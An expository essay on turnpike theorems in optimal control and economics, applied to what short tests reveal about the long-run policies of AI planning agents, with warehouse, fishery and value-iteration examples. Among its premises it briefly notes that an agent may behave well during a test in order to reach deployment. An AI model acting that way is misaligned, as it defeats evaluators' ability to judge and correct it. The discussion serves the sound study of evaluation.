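# Turnpike theorems and what short tests reveal about the long-run policies of planning AI agents

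## What a short test of a planning agent can and cannot observe

In the best-known turnpike theorem, the optimal plan for a long period moves to one steady state, stays near it for most of the time and leaves it only towards the end. Economists proved the early turnpike theorems for economies that accumulate capital, and mathematicians have since found the same pattern in engineering, games and investment. A companion result is that, as plans get longer, their first moves soon stop depending on how long the plan is. Both results bear on the problem of judging an AI agent's long-run conduct from a short test.

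AI agents are systems that take many actions in a row towards a goal, usually with a language model choosing the actions. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a human expert about a work week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This growth makes the models hard to test. In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of 228 tasks take a human eight hours or longer, and models had nearly saturated the suite a month later, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these abilities are getting harder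 to measure. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave part of the reason: very long test tasks are scarce, and the human times attached to them are often guesses.

Suppose a firm wants to hand its purchasing to such an agent. The firm can watch the agent for a few days or weeks, but it wants to know what the agent will do over many months.

The word "horizon" has at least three meanings here. METR's "time horizon" is the time humans take to complete tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "horizon" for the number of successive decisions that a task requires. Turnpike theorems concern the planning horizon, which is the number of future steps that the agent's objective counts. An agent's horizon can be long in one sense and short in another.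 A model that handles week-long tasks may have an objective that counts nothing beyond the current task, and a crude program for reordering stock may plan ten years ahead. Test length is the number of steps that evaluators observe, and it can also differ from the planning horizon.

### An agent that keeps a warehouse stocked

Suppose an agent buys goods for a warehouse. Customers want two pallets every week. A pallet sells for $1,000 and costs $600, which the agent pays when it places the order. The goods arrive three weeks later. Every pallet left in the warehouse at the end of a week costs $100 to store, and the supplier ships at most ten pallets a week.

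The *state* is everything about the present that matters for the future, which here means the pallets on the shelves and those in transit, with their arrival dates. The *action* is the size of this week's order. The *reward* is the week's sales income minus what the agent spends on orders and storage. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and it is *stationary* if it does not change with time. "Order just enough to meet demand in the week when the order will arrive" is a stationary policy.

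What the agent maximises is a weighted sum of rewards. In the notation that Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, and most of that field use for rewards and discounting, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t+\gamma^{\,T}V(s_T)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in week $t$, $T$ is the planning horizon and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever chance events the problem contains (the warehouse has none). The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each week of delay. The *terminal value* $V(s_T)$ is the worth that the objective assigns to the state in which the plan ends.

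The discount factor alone can determine whether the agent restocks at all. An order costs $600 now and brings in $1,000 three weeks later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that income is worth $970 to the agent now, so it places the order. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the income is worth only $512, so the agent lets the warehouse run empty. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, recalls that discounting is equivalent to a random end date. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no final week plans as if it did not discount but each week had a 1% chance of being the last.

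If $\gamma$ stays at 0.99 and the agent plans without an end date, its best policy is the stationary one above. Unless the warehouse starts badly overstocked, it soon settles into a steady state that makes a profit of $800 a week, with two pallets on the shelves at the start of each week, four in transit and an order for two more.

### Three ways to build a short test

In a *truncated test*, the agent's objective ends when the test ends. If the warehouse starts in its steady state, the terminal value is zero and the test lasts three weeks, the agent orders nothing, because any pallet it ordered would arrive after the end. An evaluator who took this as normal behavior would conclude that the agent never restocks. If the same test lasts 52 weeks, the agent orders two pallets in each of the first 49 weeks and none in the last three. A truncated test therefore always includes the final moves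 of a plan, and a very short test may include only those moves.

Those final moves depend heavily on the terminal value. If the objective credits the agent with $700 for every pallet it owns at the close, in transit or on the shelves, the agent orders the maximum of ten in each of the last three weeks, since each pallet costs only $600. The test's designer has priced leftover pallets slightly wrong, and this alone makes the agent build up its stock instead of running it down, with no change in the warehouse or its customers.

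A *window test* observes the first steps of an agent whose planning horizon extends beyond the test. Here the starting state matters most. If the agent starts with 20 pallets on the shelves and none in transit, it orders nothing during a five-week test. Its reason is sound and permanent, in the sense that an agent with no end date would do the same in the same states, but its first order comes in week 8, after the test ends. The record looks the same as that of the three-week truncated test, but it has a different cause and supports a different forecast.

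A *late-start test* is also short, but it begins from a state that normally arises only after a long run. If evaluators put two pallets on the shelves and four in transit, and the objective continues past the end of the test, they can see the agent order two within a single week. The test shows the agent's rule in the states where the agent will spend most of its time. However, evaluators must know those states before they have seen a long run. They can calculate them for the warehouse with a little arithmetic, but not for an agent that has spent four months accumulating notes, half-finished projects and correspondence with suppliers. A mock-up of that situation may differ from the real one in ways that change the agent's choices.

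### Two results under one name

The word "turnpike" is used for two kinds of result, one about where a system goes and one about what a planner does. In *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012) call these turnpikes on the distribution of states and turnpikes on strategies, and prove a theorem of each kind for two-player games.

The path result says that a long optimal plan spends most of its time near one steady state, the turnpike. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) describes a three-part plan that is close to optimal when the planning horizon is long. The plan steers the system to the turnpike (the *entry phase*), holds it there, then steers it to its required final state (the *exit phase*). The 52-week warehouse shows all three parts when it starts with 20 pallets. The agent runs down its stock, the warehouse stays in its steady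 state from the start of week 10 to the start of week 50, and then the pipeline empties. With a ten-year planning horizon, the entry and exit would take just as long, and all the extra time would go to the middle.

Piunovskiy states the policy result for problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. For each state $s$, let $D^*(s)$ be the set of actions that are optimal when the plan has no end. There is a whole number $K$ such that, for every planning horizon $T$ greater than $K$, each optimal action in the first $T-K$ steps belongs to $D^*(s)$. Only the last $K$ actions can fall outside this set. In the warehouse with zero terminal value, $K$ is 3, the delivery time. The theorem is most useful when $D^*(s)$ contains a single action in every state, because the early actions then follow one stationary policy whatever the terminal value is. When two actions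 tie, only one of them may be optimal in a finite plan, and which one can vary with the horizon.

Suppose evaluators watch the first $m$ steps of an optimal agent with planning horizon $T$. The policy result guarantees that every move they see belongs to the long-run policy if $m$ is at most $T-K$. A window test easily meets this condition when the agent plans far ahead. A truncated test has $m = T$, so the guarantee never covers the last $K$ moves. In the warehouse example, a five-week test yields two informative orders and three that reflect the coming end.

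Neither result implies the other. If each order carries a fixed delivery charge of $400, the agent does better to order four pallets every second week than two pallets every week, so the stock rises and falls in a repeating cycle. There is then no steady state for a path result to describe, but the policy result still holds because it requires only finitely many states and actions and some discounting. Conversely, we can infer very little about the first move of a plan from a theorem that places the middle of the plan near a steady state.

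Neither result implies that a short test shows the steady state itself. In the overstocked warehouse, the evaluators can conclude from the policy result that "order nothing" is the agent's long-run rule at 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 pallets. But they still don't know its rule for the steady state, where the warehouse will spend most of the following years. To learn how the agent will behave there, they need either a late-start test or a model of how the states will evolve, plus some reason to think that the agent's rule extends to states in which they never observed it.

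### Where the name comes from

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, found that a nation that lives for ever and values later enjoyment as much as present enjoyment should save until it reaches, or comes ever closer to, the highest rate of enjoyment it can obtain. He called that state Bliss. He also considered a man with a fixed number of years to live who wants to leave more than he started with. If the time is short, the man saves throughout; if it is long, he saves first and does his "splashing" later. Ramsey had thus described an exit phase thirty years before the turnpike was named. John von Neumann's growth model, published in German in 1937 and in English in 1945, described an economy of many industries that can expand in fixed proportions at a highest possible rate. His article inspired Paul Samuelson's first work on the subject, according to *Samuelson Turnpike and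 Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s* (2021). Khan and Piazza (2012), in *Turnpike Theory, a Current Perspective*, date Samuelson's conception to 1949. In a 1958 textbook, Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the name by comparing von Neumann's path of fastest growth to a turnpike, the American word for a toll motorway, with a network of minor roads beside it. On a long journey, the motorway is worth a detour. When the two ends lie close together and far from it, they wrote, "the best route may not touch the turnpike". Economists later also used the name for plans with no end that converge to a steady state, a usage that Khan and Piazza distinguish from the classical theorems about finite plans.

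### What the step to AI agents assumes

The theorems describe mathematical optimisers. Carrying them over to a deployed AI agent is an inference, and it needs premises that the mathematics takes for granted. Ramsey was candid about his. He assumed that the community would always have the same motives for saving, that no misfortune would sweep its savings away, and that no inventions would arrive except those that accumulated wealth itself brings about. For an agent under test the premises are these:

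1. The objective stays fixed. An operator may rewrite the agent's instructions in the third month, or the agent may lose hold of them. Chen and colleagues count quiet drift from the original goal among the ways in which language-model agents fail on long tasks.
2. The agent plans nearly optimally. Both results concern the best plan, or something close to it. An agent that copies the habits of human buyers may do well for weeks without weighing any future at all, and then its first moves carry no information about a long plan, because it has none.
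3. The world is stable. If demand doubles or the supplier goes bankrupt, the old steady state is no longer the place to be, and a rule that evaluators confirmed under the old conditions may be a poor guide to the new ones.
4. Moves are reversible. Trélat and Zuazua's basic theorem requires that the planner can steer the system from any state to any other. For plans without discounting, one condition that Piunovskiy shows to be sufficient is a state that the system can reach from everywhere, whatever the decisions. A purchasing agent that signs a ten-year exclusive contract in its first week has closed off part of the map, and a test that starts after the signature will not show whether it would sign.
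5. The objective in the test is the same as in deployment. A truncated test of an agent that will later work without an end date breaks this premise by design. An agent can also break it from its own side, if it cares about what happens after the test and behaves well in order to get there.

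## Why long optimal plans spend most of their time near one steady state

In the warehouse, the customers' steady demand for two pallets a week largely determines the steady state. More often, the planner must work out which steady state is best. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) illustrates this with a fishery model from 1973.

### A fishery with a closing date

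The state $x$ is the density of fish in a habitat that can sustain a density of at most 5. The action $u$ is the fishing rate, anywhere from 0 to 5. Time runs continuously, and the density changes at the rate

$$\dot x = x\,(5 - x - u).$$

Control theorists usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, so a negative cost is a profit. Here the planner minimises

$$\int_0^T (x + 2u - 2xu)\,dt.$$

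The catch is $xu$ and sells for 2 per unit. Each unit of fishing effort costs 2, and each unit of density costs 1. Payoffs are not discounted, and nothing after time $T$ counts.

To keep the fish density $x$ constant, the fleet must fish at the rate $u = 5 - x$. The cost per unit of time is then $2x^2 - 11x + 10$, which is lowest at $x = 2.75$. So the best steady state has a fish density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25, and the fleet earns 5.125 per unit of time there.

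The optimal plan uses only three fishing rates. If the density starts at 0.5, the fleet stays in port until the density reaches 2.75, which takes 0.48 units of time. If it starts at 4.5, the fleet fishes at the maximum rate and brings it down to 2.75 in 0.14 units. The fleet then fishes at a rate of 2.25, which holds the density steady, until 0.23 units of time remain. It then switches to the maximum rate and drives the density down to 1.68. As in the warehouse, a longer horizon lengthens only the time spent at the steady state. Starting from 0.5, a plan with $T = 1$ spends 0.29 units of time there, and a plan with $T = 100$ spends 99.29.

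Overfishing at the end is profitable because the plan ends before the stock has to recover. In the last 0.23 units of time the fleet earns 2.12, compared with the 1.19 it would have earned from the steady harvest. Overfishing in the same way earlier in the plan would lose money, because the fleet would bear the cost of the stock's recovery.

Economists would explain this with a *shadow price*, the profit that one more unit of fish would add over the rest of the plan. At the steady state the shadow price is about 1.27. At time $T$ it is zero, because no plan remains for the fish to contribute to. Faulwasser and Grüne trace the exit phase to this mismatch, and they vary the problem to show that the end conditions determine its direction. When they give the planner a reward that rises with the square of the final density, the plan ends by letting the stock build up. When they require a final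 density of 3 in a version whose best steady state is 3.64, the plan has to leave the steady state to meet the requirement. If the original objective valued each leftover unit of fish at the steady-state shadow price, the plan would have no exit phase. The warehouse agent's odd final orders had the same cause, since zero was too low a price for leftover pallets and $700 was too high.

*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) gives an example in which a company's owner divides the returns each period between consumption and reinvestment. In plans for horizons of 5 to 19 periods, investment stays near 2.23 most of the time, and the number of periods away from that level stays the same as the horizon grows. Every plan ends with the owner consuming all that is left.

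### Two definitions of "most of the time"

For most of the first fifty years after the turnpike property got its name, researchers wrote a new definition of it for each problem. Faulwasser and Grüne know of no explicit general definition before Alexander Zaslavski's 2006 book. They use two main definitions.

Let $\bar x$ be the steady state and $x^*(t)$ the state at step $t$ of an optimal plan. A problem has a *cardinality turnpike* if, for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a finite number $\nu(\varepsilon)$ such that

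$$\#\{\,t \in \{0,\dots,T-1\} : \|x^*(t) - \bar x\| > \varepsilon\,\} \le \nu(\varepsilon)$$

for every horizon $T$ and every starting state under consideration. The left side counts the steps that the plan spends farther than $\varepsilon$ from the steady state. In continuous time, the length of time away replaces the count.

The definition is strong because $\nu(\varepsilon)$ does not depend on $T$. If $\nu(\varepsilon)$ is 100, a plan of 1,000 steps spends at least 90% of them near the turnpike, and a plan of 10,000 steps at least 99%. The definition guarantees nothing about a plan of 80 steps. It also doesn't restrict when the steps away from the turnpike occur, so a plan could in principle leave in the middle and return.

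The *exponential turnpike* is stronger. It requires constants $C > 0$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1, again independent of $T$, such that

$$\|x^*(t) - \bar x\| \le C\left(\rho^{\,t} + \rho^{\,T-t}\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the plan moves away from its start, and the second grows as the end approaches. Both are tiny in the middle of a long plan, so the plan cannot stray far from the steady state there.

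A bound on the time away follows in two lines. Write $\rho = e^{-\sigma}$, so that $\sigma$ is the rate of decay. If the state is farther than $\varepsilon$ from $\bar x$, at least one of the two terms in the bracket must exceed $\varepsilon/2C$. The first does so only while $t < \frac{1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}$, and the second only when the time left is shorter than that same amount. The total time away is therefore at most

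$$\frac{2}{\sigma}\ln\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}.$$

The bound grows only logarithmically as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so halving $\varepsilon$ adds only about $1.4/\sigma$. The decay rate matters much more, since dividing $\sigma$ by ten makes the bound ten times longer.

### First moves settle before the path arrives

An example that one can solve completely shows how the two ends of a plan differ. A planner wants to keep a quantity $x$ at 1, but moving it is costly. The quantity starts at 0 and has to be back at 0 at time $T$. The planner chooses its speed $u$, so that $\dot x = u$, and minimises

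$$\int_0^T \left[(x-1)^2 + u^2\right]dt.$$

The best steady state is $x = 1$ with $u = 0$, which costs nothing. For any optimal path, the calculus of variations gives the condition $\ddot x = x - 1$, whose solutions all have the form $1 + Ae^{-t} + Be^{t}$. The requirements at the two ends fix $A$ and $B$, and the result is

$$x(t) = 1 - \frac{\cosh(t - T/2)}{\cosh(T/2)}, \qquad u(0) = \tanh(T/2).$$

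Here $\cosh z$ is the average of $e^z$ and $e^{-z}$, and $\tanh z$ rises from 0 towards 1 as $z$ grows. The path rises from 0, comes closest to 1 at its midpoint and then falls symmetrically back to 0. It satisfies the exponential definition with $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$. If the problem had no end, the path would be $1 - e^{-t}$ and the first move would be exactly 1.

| Planning horizon $T$ | Highest point of the path | First move | Last move |
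|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.995 | −0.995 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | −0.9999 |
| no end | approaches 1 | 1 | none |

At $T = 4$ the first move is within 4% of its long-run value, but the path covers less than three quarters of the distance to the steady state before turning back. The first move comes within 5% of its long-run value once $T$ exceeds about 3.7, while the path comes within 5% of the steady state only if $T$ exceeds about 7.4. The path needs twice as long because the effect of the end shrinks by a factor of $e$ for each unit of time before it, and the midpoint is only $T/2$ from the end while the first move is $T$ away.

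The last column behaves differently. With no end time, the planner's policy is $u = 1 - x$, which gives a move of +1 whenever $x = 0$. The finite plan is at $x = 0$ twice. At the start it moves up, much as under the policy, and at the end it moves down at nearly the same speed. A longer horizon doesn't correct the last move, which goes from −0.76 to almost −1. In general, the planner's velocity at time $t$ is below that of the long-run policy by about $2e^{-(T-t)}$, which depends only on the time left. The shortfall is 0.013 with five units left, 0.74 with one unit left, and 2 at the end. Lengthening a truncated test therefore adds early moves that reveal the long-run policy, but the last moves still don't reveal it.

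The planner's last moves depart from the long-run policy even when it may finish anywhere instead of having to return to 0. With a free endpoint, the steady state is the best place to be until the very end, and long plans have no exit phase. But with $T = 1$, the path ends at 0.35, where the planner has stopped moving although the long-run policy calls for a speed of 0.65. It stops because a move in the last instant would incur a penalty and leave no time to benefit from it.

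The first move depends just as little on how the plan must end. If the planner with $T = 10$ has to finish at 2 instead of 0, its first move changes by 0.0002, while its last move changes from almost −1 to just over +1. Huang and Song (2026), in *Horizon-Uniform Sensitivity and Decay of Terminal Reward Perturbations in Discrete-Time Pontryagin Systems*, prove a general version for plans that stay close to a steady state. Under their conditions, a change in the terminal reward alters the first move by at most a constant times $e^{-\alpha T}$, where $\alpha$ can be any number below the system's own decay rate. They also show that, in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, how strongly the first move responds to the starting state converges twice as fast. These calculations all omit discounting, which would slow the approach to 1 in the example above.

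### Why a plan cannot afford to stay away

The total cost of a long plan splits into parts. Trélat and Zuazua give the expansion

$$V(T, x_0, x_1) \approx T\,\ell(\bar x,\bar u) + V_f(x_0) + V_b(x_1),$$

where $\ell(\bar x, \bar u)$ is the cost per unit of time at the turnpike, $V_f$ is the extra cost of getting there from the starting state $x_0$, and $V_b$ is the extra cost of going on to the final state $x_1$. In the example above the total cost is $2\tanh(T/2)$, which tends to 2: one for the way up, one for the way back and nothing for the stay. The planner pays for entry and exit once, but a better steady state pays off in every unit of time in between. With a long enough horizon, the saving outweighs any finite cost of getting there.

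This explains why a plan should go to the best steady state if it is going to stand still somewhere. It does not explain why the plan should stand still at all, when some cunning alternation of states might be cheaper on average. The condition that excludes such alternatives is *strict dissipativity*, which builds on work by the control theorist Jan Willems in the early 1970s. It asks for a *storage function* $S$, which assigns a number to each state and which Grüne describes as an abstract energy stored in the system. For every permitted state $x$ and action $u$, with $x^+$ as the next state, it must satisfy

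$$S(x^+) - S(x) \le \ell(x,u) - \ell(\bar x,\bar u) - \alpha(\|x - \bar x\|).$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and grows with distance, and $S$ must never fall below some fixed level $-D$. A step can then have a lower cost than a step at the turnpike only if it uses up stored energy, and the energy used exceeds the reduction in cost. The excess is lost, and it grows with the state's distance from $\bar x$.

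In the fishery, the storage function $S(x) = 2x - 2\ln x$ turns the condition into an exact identity. Substituting it into the objective gives

$$\text{total cost} = -5.125\,T + 2\int_0^T (x - 2.75)^2\,dt + S(x(T)) - S(x(0)).$$

The planner can't influence the first and last terms, so it minimizes the penalty for every moment away from a density of 2.75 plus the energy left in the stock at the end. The fleet therefore holds the density at 2.75 for as long as it can, then accepts a brief penalty to run the stock down. Depleting the stock mid-plan and letting it recover would incur the penalty without lowering $S$. Grüne makes the same argument for strictly dissipative problems in general. Leaving the turnpike and returning is worse than staying, but leaving without returning can be better, so optimal plans typically leave only at the end.

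The step from the inequality to a bound on time away is short. Add up the inequality over all $T$ steps of an optimal plan, and let $K$ be the number of steps farther than $\varepsilon$ from $\bar x$. Each of these loses at least $\alpha(\varepsilon)$, so

$$\text{total cost} \ge T\,\ell(\bar x,\bar u) + K\,\alpha(\varepsilon) - S(x_0) - D.$$

Now suppose that the planner can reach the steady state at some finite extra cost $E$, which also covers any journey that the end conditions demand. One available plan is to go there and stay, so the optimal plan costs no more than $T\,\ell(\bar x,\bar u) + E$. Comparing the two gives

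$$K \le \frac{E + S(x_0) + D}{\alpha(\varepsilon)}.$$

The horizon has dropped out, and this is the cardinality turnpike.

The argument works for general nonlinear problems, but the bound can be very loose. In the example with the target of 1, the storage function can be zero everywhere, $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ is $\varepsilon^2$ and the optimal cost is below 2. For a tolerance of 0.05, the bound on time spent away from the steady state is therefore $2/0.0025 = 800$ units. The exponential definition gives a bound of 7.4, and the true figure for a long plan is about 6. An evaluator who knows only that a problem is strictly dissipative knows that a turnpike exists, but has no useful estimate of how long an agent takes to reach it.

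Strict dissipativity also covers planners that are slightly worse than optimal. If a plan is $\delta$ worse than the best one, the same argument holds with $\delta$ added to the numerator. Faulwasser and Grüne report that, for controllable systems in discrete time, strict dissipativity is equivalent to a turnpike for both optimal and near-optimal plans. This helps when applying the theory to AI agents, which are at best nearly optimal. But the bound limits only how much time a near-optimal plan spends away from the steady state. The planner could incur the extra loss $\delta$ at any point, including during the opening moves that a window test records.

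It also matters that $S$ is bounded below. In another of Grüne's examples, the state doubles at every step unless the planner counteracts it, so that $x^+ = 2x + u$, and the planner minimizes only the total control effort, measured by $u^2$ at each step. If the state has to stay between −2 and 2, long plans hold it near 0, where little effort is needed, and switch the control off shortly before the end. Without those limits, the optimal plan uses no control, the state grows without bound and the turnpike disappears. A suitable storage function here is $-x^2/2$, which is bounded below only if $x$ is bounded.

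### Deviations that fade from the start and from the end

A different proof uses the conditions that every optimal plan has to satisfy, and it yields the exponential version directly. Trélat and Zuazua carry it out for linear dynamics, $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, with a quadratic cost that penalises every deviation of the state and the action from their targets. Their argument follows the state together with its vector of shadow prices, which they call the costate. Let $z$ be the deviation of this pair from its value at the turnpike. The optimality conditions then reduce to

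$$\dot z = Mz$$

for a fixed matrix $M$. Its eigenvalues, the roots of the system, determine how each component of $z$ grows or shrinks. Half of them have negative real parts and half have positive ones, and none lies exactly in between.

Components with negative roots shrink from the start, at least as fast as $e^{-\nu t}$ for some $\nu > 0$. Components with positive roots grow towards the end, so they must be small everywhere else, on the order of $e^{-\nu(T-t)}$. Adding the two gives the exponential turnpike for the states, actions and shadow prices. In the worked example, the roots −1 and +1 give the terms $Ae^{-t}$ and $Be^{t}$ in the general solution.

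The proof needs *controllability*, the ability to steer the system between any two states. If part of the system oscillated forever and no action could influence it, $M$ would have roots with real part zero. A turnpike does not strictly require full controllability. Faulwasser and Grüne give a weaker necessary condition: from every starting state under consideration, some choice of actions must bring the system close to the steady state within a fixed time and keep it there. *Turnpike properties in nonlinear system identification* (2026) also treats such conditions as standard and generally necessary in optimal control. For linear systems with a constant drift, *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) proves that a turnpike requires a steady state to exist and may be possible from only some starting states.

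A planner that can reach the steady state also needs an objective that gives it a reason to go there. *Turnpike Properties for Exploratory Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control with Indefinite Cost Functionals* (2026) contains an example with the dynamics $\dot x = -x + 3u$. The cost meets the usual positivity conditions, but the optimal state grows as $e^{2t}$. A cost of $(u - x)^2$ would have this effect, because it penalizes any difference between the action and the state but not the size of either. The example lacks *detectability*, which requires the cost to penalize any drift that would not die out by itself.

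### How much of this carries over to complicated problems

For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Trélat and Zuazua's exponential bound holds for all starting and final states. Their main theorem for nonlinear problems is local. It guarantees a plan with an exponential turnpike among the plans that stay in some neighbourhood of the steady state, but does not rule out that a very different plan would have a lower cost. To extend the theorem to all plans, they need strict dissipativity everywhere, a unique best plan and a unique best steady state. They call global dissipativity "difficult (not to say impossible) to check on practical examples".

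Global results exist for particular nonlinear problems. *Global exponential turnpike properties for optimal control of the viscous Burgers equation* (2026) proves one for a standard simplified model of fluid flow, provided the target the planner tries to match is small enough. Without that condition, more than one long-run pattern may be a candidate for the turnpike.

Where no proof is available, Grüne suggests solving the problem numerically for several starting states and horizons and comparing the solutions. A turnpike is easy to see this way, though he counts this only as evidence, not proof. Computing a storage function would settle the question, but for general nonlinear problems the effort grows rapidly with the number of state variables. A purchasing agent with a memory full of correspondence has far more state variables than a fishery, and nobody has written down its dynamics. Varying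 the horizon is the more realistic check for such an agent, provided that evaluators can control how far ahead its objective extends.

A pattern shared by the optimal plans for all long finite horizons can still be a bad policy when there is no final date. Della Rossa, Freddi and Alves Lima (2026), in *Pattern preservation in finite to infinite-horizon optimal control problems for dissipative systems*, discuss an example that can be read as a choice between saving and spending. Capital $x$ starts at 1 and grows at the rate $ux$, where $u$ is the share of output that the owner reinvests. The owner consumes the rest, $(1-u)x$, and wants to maximize total consumption. For any horizon longer than one unit of time, the best plan reinvests everything until one unit of time remains and then consumes everything. All these plans therefore start by reinvesting everything. But an owner with no final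 date who followed that rule would never consume anything, which is the worst possible result, whereas one who consumed all output from the first day would have unlimited total consumption. Capital in this problem can grow without limit, so there is no steady state for long plans to settle near. Della Rossa and colleagues prove that, for a large class of problems, this failure cannot occur if the system is dissipative with a storage function that stays below any given level only on a bounded set of states.

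## How many steps of lookahead fix the first move

The example of the owner who reinvests for ever shows that the first moves of long finite plans can settle on a policy that is worthless when there is no final date. Discounting rules this out if the problem has finitely many states and actions. Shapiro's *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* (1968) proved the policy result for such *Markov decision processes*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action: once the planning horizon is long enough, every optimal first move is also optimal for a plan with no end. Shapiro also gave an upper bound on the horizon required, which evaluators need before they can trust a truncated test.

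### Working backwards from the last step

Let $V_n(s)$ be the highest discounted total that an agent can expect from state $s$ with $n$ steps to go. $V_0$ is the terminal value. For every longer horizon,

$$V_n(s)=\max_a Q_n(s,a),\qquad Q_n(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Applying this formula over and over is called *value iteration*. Each pass adds one step to the front of the plan, and the action with the highest $Q_n(s,a)$ is the optimal first move for horizon $n$. As $n$ grows, $V_n$ and $Q_n$ approach $V$ and $Q$, the corresponding values for the endless problem.

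Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, define the *turnpike integer* $N$ as the smallest horizon such that, at that horizon and every longer one, all optimal first moves are also optimal for the endless problem. In the warehouse with zero terminal value, $N$ is 4, because an order placed with three weeks or fewer to go arrives too late to sell. ($N$ is one more than the smallest possible $K$ in the policy result above.)

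The definition has to cover every longer horizon because a planner can choose the right first move at one horizon and the wrong one at a longer horizon. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a one-step planner goes left. A two-step planner goes right because it counts the 50, discounted to 45, but not the loss that follows. With three or more steps, the right branch is worth only 4.5, so the planner goes left again. $N$ is therefore 3, even though the one-step planner already chooses correctly.

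In an example from Feinberg and He, this goes on much longer. The agent chooses once between two streams of rewards. The steady stream pays 0.75 and then 0.5 at every later step, while the alternating stream pays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the alternating stream is slightly better in the endless problem, worth 50.2513 against 50.25. A planner with an odd horizon always chooses it. A planner with an even horizon chooses the steady stream up to a horizon of 526, because its plan ends just after one of the zeros. Truncated tests of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 steps would therefore all give the same wrong answer, though a test of 101 steps would give the right one.

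The turnpike integer here is 527. It would be 29 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 7,597 at $\gamma = 0.999$, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The two streams differ very little in value, so an agent that plans only nearly optimally might choose either. But agreement among tests of several lengths is weaker evidence than it looks if the lengths share a property, such as being even or whole numbers of weeks.

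When two actions tie in the endless problem, the best first move may keep changing as the horizon grows. If the steady stream's first payment rises from 0.75 to about 0.7513, the two streams are worth exactly the same over an endless future. Planners with even horizons then prefer the steady stream and planners with odd horizons prefer the alternating one, however long the horizon. $N$ is 1 because both choices are optimal in the long run, but a test of any length can't predict which one a planner with a different horizon will choose.

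### A horizon that is always long enough

Suppose that no reward is larger than $R$ in size and that the terminal value is zero. Stopping an endless plan after $n$ steps then removes only the later rewards, whose discounted total is at most $\gamma^n R + \gamma^{n+1}R + \dots = \gamma^n R/(1-\gamma)$ in size. Each $Q_n(s,a)$ therefore lies within this distance of $Q(s,a)$.

The second fact is that in the endless problem the best action in each state beats the best suboptimal one by some positive amount. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest such action gap in any state. Shortening the horizon to $n$ steps can lower the value of the right action by at most $\gamma^n R/(1-\gamma)$ and raise that of a wrong one by at most the same amount. A wrong action can win only if the two errors together are at least as large as $\Delta$. It cannot win if

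$$n > \frac{\ln\!\big(2R/((1-\gamma)\Delta)\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

Piunovskiy proves Shapiro's theorem in the same way, by waiting until the error in the values is less than half the action gap. For $R = 1$ the formula gives:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Sufficient horizon, $\Delta = 0.1$ | Sufficient horizon, $\Delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51 | 73 |
| 0.99 | 757 | 986 |
| 0.999 | 9,899 | 12,200 |

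The discount factor affects the horizon far more than the action gap does. In the table, reducing the gap to a tenth of its size lengthens the horizon by 23% to 43%, while bringing $\gamma$ ten times closer to 1 makes it more than ten times as long.

The unit of time matters too, because $\gamma$ applies to each step. If an agent takes a thousand actions a day and discounts by 1% a day, its discount factor per action is about 0.99999. With $R = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the formula requires about 1.4 million actions, or nearly four years.

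The formula gives an upper bound, and the true $N$ is often much smaller. For the two streams at $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 1,192 steps, more than twice the true figure of 527. The bound has to allow for the worst rewards that could follow the horizon, such as $R$ at every step after the wrong action's plan ends. A tighter bound requires knowing which late rewards are possible.

### One now or ten later

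Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait and receive 10 after 20 steps, and there are no other rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the later reward is worth $10 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 1.22$ now, so the best long-run choice is to wait. But a truncated test of 20 steps or fewer ends before the later reward arrives, so the agent takes the 1, and it waits only when the test has at least 21 steps.

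So $N$ is 21, while the general bound gives 65. The bound is larger because it allows for a reward of 10 at every step beyond the horizon, and this problem has only one. Someone who knew the payment schedule could find $N$ directly from it, just as the warehouse's turnpike integer follows from the delivery time.

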